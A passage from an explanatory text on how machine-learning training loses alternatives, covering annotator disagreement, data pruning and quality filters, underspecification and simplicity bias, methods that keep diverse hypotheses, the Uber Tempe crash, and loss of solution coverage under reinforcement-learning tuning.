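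One version used a separate network for each annotator. Another used a shared network with a separate output layer for each annotator, so every label helped to train the shared part. Both versions then took a majority vote over the predicted labels. The table compares these votes with the human majority. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the human majority considered hateful, and F1 combines precision with recall.

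| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| Separate network for each annotator | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| Shared network, separate output layers | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% |

The shared network had the best F1 and took only about 9% longer to train than the ordinary one. Its F1 was higher because it flagged fewer harmless posts, but it also missed more hateful ones, and recall fell by almost nine points. Despite its better F1, it may be the worse choice for a site that wants to find as much hate speech as possible.

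Results on GoEmotions, a collection of posts labelled with emotions, were less favourable. The shared network did better than the ordinary one on two emotions and worse on four. Many of the 82 annotators had labelled few posts, and some had no positive examples of a given emotion. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the shared network did better on four emotions, although the ranges still overlapped. The method therefore works best for annotators with many labels, and it is still hard to represent someone with an unusual perspective who labelled only a few posts.

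The separate predictions were more useful as a measure of uncertainty. Their disagreement matched the annotators' disagreement better than standard estimates did, and on average it was more than three times as high when the final answer was wrong as when it was right. A moderator could use this to choose which posts to review. But if the website uses only the final vote, it still discards the minority view, as it would if the labels had been combined by majority vote before training.

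Researchers have since developed this approach further. In the shared task *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), participants predict both the distribution of labels and each annotator's label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a large language model examples of an annotator's past labels and asked it to predict new ones. Combining these predictions produced soft labels that were competitive with those from other methods. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree, which should help when each person has labelled only a few items.

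### Disagreement about which answer is better

Developers of language models collect similar judgements when they ask people which of two answers they prefer. They use the choices to train a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score. The usual formula is

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If three of five annotators prefer A to B, training on all five votes leads to a gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4, between the scores for A and B. Training on the majority label keeps widening the gap. A scores higher in both cases, so later training to maximise the score favours A, even for users who would prefer B. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that methods designed to respect disagreement can still select one answer and lose other acceptable ones.

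Disagreement in such data is common. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them. Even so, the crowd workers' and experts' choices produced the same ranking of the six models, partly because there were so few models. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with a probability of 0.86.

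Reward models may also be least reliable on disputed answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares reward-model scores with average human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.33 over all answers, but it ranged from about 0.34 down to almost zero in subsets of the most disputed answers. Some drop is likely even for a good reward model, because averages of conflicting ratings tend to fall near the middle of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict.

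Some of this disagreement does not belong in the reward. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators express stable preferences, while others form a weak preference on the spot or choose without having one. Separating these cases requires records of each annotator's choices, which many datasets lack, including HelpSteer2, which publishes only combined scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests reward models that predict the spread of scores as well as the average, which would at least mark an answer as disputed.

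### Examples that a network wavers on

Developers can also remove whole examples from the training data. To find out which examples matter, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability that a language model gave to each example's label after every pass through the data. They call the average of these probabilities "confidence" and their standard deviation "variability". Examples with low variability are easy to learn if confidence is high and hard to learn if it is low. Examples with high variability are called "ambiguous" because the model shifts between answers.

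They then trained new models, each on a third of the data. Each WinoGrande sentence has a blank that the model must fill with one of two words. The last column gives accuracy on WSC, an independently created set of similar problems.

| Training examples from WinoGrande | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
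| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the ambiguous third gave results 1.6 points better on the new problems than training on everything. The gain is small, but Swayamdipta and colleagues found similar gains on three other datasets. Training on only the clean, easy examples gave worse results on both tests than training on a third chosen at random.

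When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of the data, it did no better than guessing. The model learned once they replaced a tenth of that subset with easy examples. Examples that seem redundant in a full dataset can become essential after a developer removes most of the others like them.

Hard examples were often mislabelled or ambiguous. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple detector to recognise deliberately mislabelled examples by the model's low confidence in their labels, then applied it to the original data. Without seeing the existing labels, they relabelled a sample of the examples it flagged. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%. The detector was useful, but about a quarter to a third of the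 examples it flagged were sound.

Human annotators also often disagreed about the low-confidence examples. A filter that removes these examples will therefore tend to remove errors, ambiguous cases and differences of perspective together. Someone has to look at the examples to tell these three apart.

### Pruning data by difficulty

Data pruning means removing training examples, usually to make training cheaper. Many methods score examples by difficulty. According to *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), dropping the very hardest examples improved results on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the data was removed in total, but not when only 50% was. The hardest examples are often noisy, and noise probably does more damage when fewer good examples remain to outweigh it. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that weight pruning helped when many labels were wrong. But *Data Pruning* (2026), which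 reviews this research, notes that few data-pruning experiments deliberately include wrong labels, so it is unclear how noisy a dataset must be before such filtering helps.

Data pruning also affects some classes more than others. The standard approach scores examples with a model that has already trained on them. *UNSEEN* (2025) reports that, under this approach, differences in accuracy between classes grew rapidly as more data was removed. The differences stayed smaller when the scoring model had not seen the examples. *RCAP* (2026) reports that two leading methods that choose new subsets during training can keep average accuracy high while doing badly on the worst group. This can happen even when every class has the same number of examples, because some classes are harder to learn, as cats and dogs are in CIFAR-10.

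Developers can reduce this harm by deciding how many examples to keep from each class. *DRoP* (2024) gives larger quotas to classes on which a model trained on all the data does badly. With half of CIFAR-100 removed, this raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% but lowered average performance by just under 6%. Removing data can therefore help the weakest class if most of it comes from classes that are already easy. The method needs class labels, though, and can't protect a rare kind of image within a class.

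Later work supports, within limits, the finding that uncertain examples are valuable. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) also keeps examples on which a model's predictions are uncertain, and identifies them early in training. It warns that all such scores, including its own, select a biased sample and give poor accuracy when a developer removes most of the data. To address this, it adjusts the selection according to how much data will be removed.

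### Filtering text for quality

Developers of language models filter web text on a much larger scale, and the text has no class labels to show what they removed. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists 16 filters in its study of how African American Language appears in training data. Some check whether a text is in English, and others use a language model to rate it. A common type scores a text by how closely it resembles a collection the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia.

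Such a filter can remove much of a dialect from the training data even if no one intends it to. Suppose 5% of documents are in a dialect that is rare in the reference collection, and the filter keeps 20% of them but 60% of the rest. The dialect's share of the training data falls from 5% to about 1.7%. The effect on perplexity would be hard to see if the test text had passed through the same filter.

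*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reproduced a filter of this kind that used Wikipedia, books and news as its examples of good text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) discusses that study and concludes from it that a quality filter contains a judgement about whose writing is preferable, although developers often assume it is neutral. *AboutMe* (2024) points out that these filters are sometimes described too vaguely to reproduce, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check what text was left out of a particular model's training data.

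Some filtering is clearly useful, since web pages contain a lot of noise. But according to the survey, it is an open question whether quality filters in particular help. The developers of RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, did not use them and put more computation into removing duplicates.

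## Training that settles on one explanation when several fit

Training can remove an alternative even when the developer keeps every label and every training example. The photographs of cows on grass leave the task underspecified, because a network can learn either the animal's shape or the background. Suppose the network has to tell cows from camels, and every camel in the training photographs stands on sand. A rule based on shape and one based on the colour of the ground then both score perfectly, in training and on a test set from the same source.

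D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong rule earns a higher score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A network that uses the marks may score better than one that ignores them, because the doctor may have known something the photograph doesn't show. Any network trained for accuracy on those photographs would tend to learn the same shortcut. In the cows and camels example, the better rule scores just as well as the shortcut, so small accidents of training can determine which one a network learns. Two networks trained in the same way may then fail on different inputs.

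### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The problem also occurs in models much simpler than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard model of an epidemic, in which infections at first grow at the rate

growth rate = β − 1 ÷ D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If β is 0.5 and D is 5, the growth rate is 0.3 per day. It is also 0.3 if β is 0.35 and D is 20. Early infection counts fit both pairs equally well, but the forecasts differ greatly. At the peak, about 23% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values and about 58% with the second.

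In another of their examples, researchers remove alternatives deliberately. To predict a medical trait from a person's genes, they often group genetic variants that tend to occur together, then keep only one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure that kept different variants. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their results varied much more on people classed as "non-British". A model's score in one group was only weakly related to its score in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).

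In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a neural network image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on distorted versions of the test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
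| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The 50 networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones the best and worst were probably about 11 points apart. If errors on single images were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 0.2 points, so some networks must have been better at handling pixelation in general. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks these were.

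The variation depended heavily on the kind of test. On ObjectNet, the closest of these tests to a natural change of setting, accuracy varied only slightly more than on ordinary images. Pairs of networks disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, but each network got about three-quarters of the images wrong, so many disagreements were between two wrong answers. A larger network trained on far more photographs varied less on pixelated images (0.8 points) and more on images with changed contrast (1.9 points), so scale did not remove the variation.

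Pixelation shows that the networks differed, but not which rules they had learned. A test with the language model BERT gives a better idea of what such rules can be. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT five times from scratch and then trained each copy 20 separate times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings from all 100 resulting models correlated well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other occupations. Across the models, the correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Models that relied less on gender did about as well on the standard test, so the task did not require the stereotype.

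The medical results from D'Amour and colleagues are less certain. Ten versions of a network that diagnoses skin conditions seemed to vary more in accuracy on some skin types than on the whole test set. For three of the four skin types checked, small samples could easily explain the variation. The p-value for the fourth was 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests.

Removing an alternative can also help if the developer knows which one is wrong. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. It relied partly on the time of day and on which blood tests staff had ordered, both of which depend on a hospital's routines. When the researchers changed these details in the test data, performance fell and varied more between versions of the model. In a preliminary experiment, a model they trained without the time of day did equally well on the standard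 test.

### Why networks learn the simplest rule

Training is more likely to settle on some rules than on others. In the cow example, the colour of the ground is probably easier to learn than the shape of an animal seen from many angles. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this tendency to learn simple rules, known as simplicity bias, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A cue that is low for one label and high for the other needs one piece, a single cut-off, while a cue whose values alternate between the labels in five bands needs four.

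Shah and colleagues built artificial datasets in which several such cues each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled cues between examples so that they no longer matched the label. Shuffling the simplest cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others together left it unchanged. This happened even when there were 249 complex cues and only one simple one. The networks did learn the complex cues when the researchers removed the simple one.

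They also made composite images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four common network designs used only the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. The two cues were not quite equal, because the digit allowed 100% accuracy and so was the better cue as well as the simpler one.

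In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple cue only 95% accurate and kept every complex cue at 100%. The networks still relied on the simple cue alone and scored about 94–95% on new examples. They got more than 98% of the training examples right, probably by memorising many of those whose labels the simple cue did not determine. Simplicity bias can therefore lower ordinary test accuracy too, at least in data of this kind.

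Real photographs are harder to divide into cues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because cues are easier to define in them. A real network may use a mixture of shape and background, as some of the BERT models used gender more than others did. Training several networks separately may not preserve the missing rule, since Shah and colleagues found that every network in such a group ignored the complex cues.

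### How one cue starves another

The usual training loss gives one reason why a network may stop learning after it finds an easy cue. For a classifier with two labels, each training example pushes the weight attached to a cue by an amount proportional to

push = (1 − p) × s

where p is the probability that the network already gives to the correct label and s is the strength of the cue, meaning the size of the signal it produces in the network. At the start, p is about 0.5. Once the colour of the ground has raised p to 0.99, the push towards learning the cow's shape is only a fiftieth of what it was. The shape is still in every photograph, but the network has almost no error left for it to correct.

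A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a network adds up one contribution from the ground and one from the shape, both starting at zero, and training stops when p reaches 0.99. The contributions must then total about 4.6. Because a stronger cue both receives a larger push and has more effect per unit of weight, the contributions are proportional to the squares of the strengths. If the shape has a strength of 1, the results are:

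| Strength of ground cue | Contribution of ground | Contribution of shape | Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 6% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

All three networks give the correct label 99% probability on every training photograph. The last one has learned something about shape, but far too little to outweigh the sand.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. In its setting, one cue appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some, and the more frequent cue slows the learning of the less frequent one. A cue that matters mainly for rare inputs is therefore learned more slowly when those inputs also contain a common cue that gives the right answer in training.

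Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined starvation more generally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first would lower the trained network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength interact during training. The proof applies to very wide networks that behave almost like linear models, with two labels and a small interaction between the features. Because of these limits, they also ran experiments on ordinary networks.

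As a remedy, they proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

loss = usual loss + ½ × λ × (network's output)²

The penalty discourages extreme confidence, so a network gains less by relying more heavily on one cue. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%. Spectral decoupling raised it to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network still learned the colour cue but was less confident in it, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it.

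Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did in these images, so the two rules did not fit equally well. Accuracy on the training images fell from 91.1% to 70.0% with spectral decoupling, so a developer choosing by that score would have rejected it. The researchers tuned the method's settings on the test images, as is usual for this dataset, but a developer facing an unknown change could not do that.

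CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces that Hooker and colleagues used to study pruning, is closer to a practical case. With ordinary training, average accuracy on hair colour was 94.6%, but accuracy on the worst group was 40.4%. Spectral decoupling raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. This version of spectral decoupling had four settings to tune. Blond men are the rarest group, so starvation may partly explain why Hooker and colleagues found low accuracy on them even before pruning.

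Unlike those two datasets, the cow photographs contain no examples in which the easy cue gives the wrong answer. In the calculation above, a penalty on the output would make the network less confident but leave the ratio between the two contributions unchanged. The developer needs information from outside the training data to learn which rule is right.

Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation can be useful when the strongest cue remains reliable in use, because failing to learn weaker cues can protect a network from fitting chance patterns. For example, the colour of the ground is a good rule for identifying cows if the network will only ever be shown cows on grass.

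### Training a network to disagree with itself

A developer can try to keep both rules until there is evidence to choose between them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a network that has several output layers, called heads, on top of shared earlier layers. The method also needs unlabelled photographs from the setting where the developer plans to use the network. It works as follows:

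1. Train every head to predict the labels of the training photographs.
2. At the same time, run the unlabelled photographs through the network and penalise any two heads whose answers depend on each other.
3. If necessary, also penalise a head whose answers on the unlabelled photographs depart from the expected proportions of cows and camels, so that it can't label everything "cow".
4. After training, rank the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, and have a person label the few at the top.
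5. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The penalty in the second step is the mutual information between two heads' answers,

I = sum over all pairs of answers of Pr(a, b) × ln[Pr(a, b) ÷ (Pr(a) × Pr(b))]

where a is one head's answer and b is the other's. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head uses shape and the other uses the ground, knowing one answer tells nothing about the other, so I is zero. If both use shape, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if one head always gives the opposite answer to the other, because both would still depend on the same cue. This is why Lee and colleagues penalise dependence instead of simply rewarding disagreement.

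In the cow example, the heads would disagree about a photograph of a cow on a beach, so the developer could choose between them by labelling that one photograph. Labelling a cow on grass would not help, because the heads would agree about it.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of water birds and land birds. In the labelled data, every water bird appeared against water and every land bird against land, while the unlabelled data included the other combinations. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The method, with two heads and 16 new labels, reached 82.4%. An ensemble of two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and using new labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. The labels helped little because neither network had learned a good alternative. The new method had the advantage of training on the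 unlabelled photographs, which the ordinary ensemble did not use.

On the composite images of digits and vehicles, the method reached more than 75% accuracy when the correct answer depended on the vehicle and the digit no longer matched it. Three other training methods did no better than guessing. On a large collection of tissue images, the method detected tumours at a hospital absent from the labelled data with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data.

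The results on CelebA were much weaker. On the original dataset, which contains some blond men, the new method reached only 55.0% on the worst group. JTT, an earlier method that gives extra weight to training examples that a first network got wrong, reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it using group labels. Without those labels, JTT reached 40.6%, below the new method's 55.0%. The new method therefore has an advantage when the developer doesn't know the groups, but it does not reliably recover the rule needed to classify a rare group correctly.

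### When there are no suitable photographs

The method needs unlabelled data in which the cues do not always appear together. If every unlabelled cow also stands on grass, the shape rule and the ground rule give the same answers, and the penalty treats them as one rule. It may then push a head towards another pattern that is useless for recognising animals. A developer can collect photographs of cows on beaches, but may not think of that possibility.

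Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, tried to generate the missing images with a diffusion model, a network that produces new images. They trained it on data in which several cues always occurred together, but it still produced some new combinations, such as a shape in a colour that the shape never had in training. The researchers then trained groups of 100 classifiers to disagree about either these generated images or real ones with mixed cues.

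The table gives results for simple drawn shapes that differ in colour, size, orientation and outline. The accuracy figures are for new images in which the cues still occur together. The researchers tried five penalties, including the one adapted from Lee and colleagues and another that rewarded a large divergence between the classifiers' predicted probabilities.

| Training | Classifiers that mainly used colour | Average accuracy |
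|---|---|---|
| No disagreement | 100% | 100% |
| Adapted from Lee and colleagues, real images | 91% | 74.4% |
| Adapted from Lee and colleagues, generated images | 94% | 90.4% |
| Large divergence, real images | 68% | 58.3% |
| Large divergence, generated images | 75% | 61.8% |

The generated images worked nearly as well as real ones for making classifiers use different cues, but most classifiers still used colour. The stronger penalty moved more of them to other cues but greatly lowered average accuracy. Any of the four cues was enough for a perfect score on these images, so a classifier that had properly learned another rule would have stayed accurate. The drop means that many classifiers became worse without learning a good alternative. The researchers assigned each classifier to the cue on which it scored highest, even if that score was poor, so the share that avoided colour probably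 overstates how many useful rules they recovered.

### Several adaptations to the same new inputs

Underspecification can return after training if a model continues to adjust itself in use. In test-time adaptation, a program changes some of a network's weights to suit new inputs, such as blurred photographs, without knowing their labels. A common method reduces the entropy of the network's predictions,

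entropy = −(sum over labels of q × ln q)

where q is the probability of each label. Entropy is low when the network is confident, whether or not it is right. A network that gives a cow on a beach a 99% probability of being a cow has an entropy of 0.056, and so does one that gives it a 99% probability of being a camel.

In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one such method five times on strongly blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. All five runs ended with an entropy between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy was not the most accurate.

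Their own method keeps several copies of the network's normalisation weights, which rescale the signals between layers, and shares all other weights. Each copy adapts separately, with a penalty that keeps the copies from becoming too similar, and the program combines their predictions. The version that worked best penalises copies that respond similarly to small changes in the input. Unlike Lee and colleagues' method, this one collects no labels, so it provides no way to tell which copy is right.

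Shamsi and colleagues report the following improvements on distorted ImageNet photographs:

| Setting | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Several kinds of distortion mixed together | 3–4% |
| One photograph at a time | 2–3% |
| Changing proportions of the labels | 1–2.5% |

Much of the benefit may come simply from having several copies. With one photograph at a time, combining copies without a diversity penalty improved one network's average accuracy by 2.23% over the strongest earlier method, so the penalty can account for only a small part of the 2–3% gain in that setting. The improvements are also small compared with the 12-point range between the five runs on blurred photographs, although that range comes from a single kind of distortion.

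### The Tempe crash

A system can also settle on one explanation at a time and discard what it learned under the previous one. On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

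The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement. It treated an unknown object without a history as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Her successive positions showed that she was crossing the road, whichever label was correct, but the system did not predict that she would enter the car's path until it was too late to avoid her.

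Engineers had chosen to drop the tracking history, and the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so this was not underspecification in the strict sense. The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and its design then delayed the response by a second to avoid braking for false alarms.

The Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It did not name the lost tracking history as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their over-reliance on automation, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs,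 and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

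## Optimising for reward and losing alternative answers

A language model can answer the same question in many ways, because it gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers often use reinforcement learning to tune a trained model further so that its answers get a higher reward. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on computer code, or from a reward model trained on human preferences. The model writes several answers to each question, and the tuning program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This can make the model lose correct but unusual answers.

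### Why tuning concentrates probability

Tuning tries to raise the expected reward,

expected reward = sum over answers y of π(y) × r(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and r(y) is the reward for it. The highest value comes from putting all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. If two good answers earn 1.0 and 0.9, any probability left on the second lowers the total, even if the difference between them is only noise. If two correct solutions both earn 1, a model that always gives the first does as well as one that alternates, so nothing in this objective keeps the second.

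Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = expected reward − β × KL

KL = sum over answers y of π(y) × ln[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)]

Here π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β). Suppose the answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 are the only ones, and they start out equally probable. The first answer ends with 73% of the probability when β is 0.1, and more than 99% when β is 0.02.

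This formula would not remove a rare correct answer. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and β is 0.2, a correct answer with a starting probability of 5% ends with 89%. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, therefore argues that rare answers disappear because training sees too few samples. GRPO, a widely used tuning algorithm, samples a small group of answers to each question, often eight, and gives each answer a push of

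push = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

If one answer in eight is correct, the correct answer gets a push of about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing directly from that question. This happens in 66% of groups of eight when the correct answer has a probability of 5%, and in 92% when it has a probability of 1%. Easier questions keep changing the same weights. If those changes make the rare answer less probable, the model is even less likely to sample it, which it must do before training can reinforce it.

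### One-sample accuracy and coverage

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves the first with probability 0.5 per sample and the second with probability 0.05. After tuning, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

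| Samples per problem | Coverage, starting model | Coverage, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

Tuning raises one-sample accuracy from 0.275 to 0.45, but the starting model does better with three or more samples, and with 100 it almost always solves both problems. This advantage is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the samples, for example by running tests on a program.

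Coverage can't show whether an answer has disappeared or only become very improbable. If tuning had lowered the second probability to 0.001 instead of 0, 100 samples would solve that problem about 10% of the time and 1,000 samples about 63% of the time.

### Does tuning add solutions?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after tuning with automatically checked rewards. The tuned models did better with one sample per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes existing solutions easier to sample and does not add new ones.

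In one experiment, they tuned Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | One-sample accuracy, training problems | One-sample accuracy, test problems | Coverage with 256 samples, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in test accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss of coverage came later. The early loss was small, and it depended on the algorithm. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same test, three ended with slightly higher coverage than the starting model.

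They also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics contest, the starting model solved 23. The tuned model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the tuned model failed to solve four that the starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had not.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that coverage counts lucky guesses. A model that samples 1,000 answers to a maths problem may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. They therefore counted a correct answer only if a second language model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, a tuned 32-billion-weight model beat its starting model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of samples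 up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

Guessing probably explains only part of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning for the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test. The second model used by Wen and colleagues is also fallible. It sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same reasoning, so they ran it several times and compared ways of combining the verdicts.

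In another reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that coverage falls but dispute what this means. They followed the problems that a starting model had failed to solve in 256 samples. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so total coverage fell. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples, coverage on difficult tests rose above the starting model's. The training signal came entirely from making wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for all other answers.

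It is hard to say whether those solutions were new. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so a problem may look unsolvable even though the model can already solve it on rare occasions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the distinction between new and very improbable solutions matters less than it seems, because making familiar steps more reliable can let a model reach solutions that were previously inaccessible. For example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time completes all 20 in about one of every 1,250 attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in more than one of every three, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

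Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, then tuned it with GRPO. Tuning on common digits reduced coverage. Tuning on rare digits raised it at first, but coverage later fell as the network forgot the common ones. From this and similar experiments with language models, they conclude that training on hard problems extends what a model can solve, but that forgetting easier ones can hide the gain. This would explain why studies report improvements mainly on unfamiliar tasks, where the starting model has little to forget.

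The two camps can interpret the same kind of result differently. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report a run where one-sample accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and coverage with 256 samples rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge before training. The starting model's 94.5% coverage supports that for most problems, but it doesn't explain the 2.4-point gain.

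These studies show that tuning can increase coverage, but that continued tuning often removes more than it adds. They don't establish whether the added solutions are new or were already possible but very unlikely.

### Solutions the model no longer starts

A tuned model may fail to produce a solution because it can no longer complete it, or only because it never starts it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated these cases using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For 4, 5, 7 and 9 with a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution to a puzzle, so Zhou and Li could measure the share that a model found in 320 attempts.

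They tuned a model with 3 billion weights and tested it at several stages:

| Training steps | One-sample accuracy | Coverage with 256 samples | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage rose steeply, then fell, but ended higher than it started. The early rise may have little to do with arithmetic, since less than 3% of the untuned model's answers were in the required format. After step 50, the model lost alternative solutions even to puzzles it could still solve.

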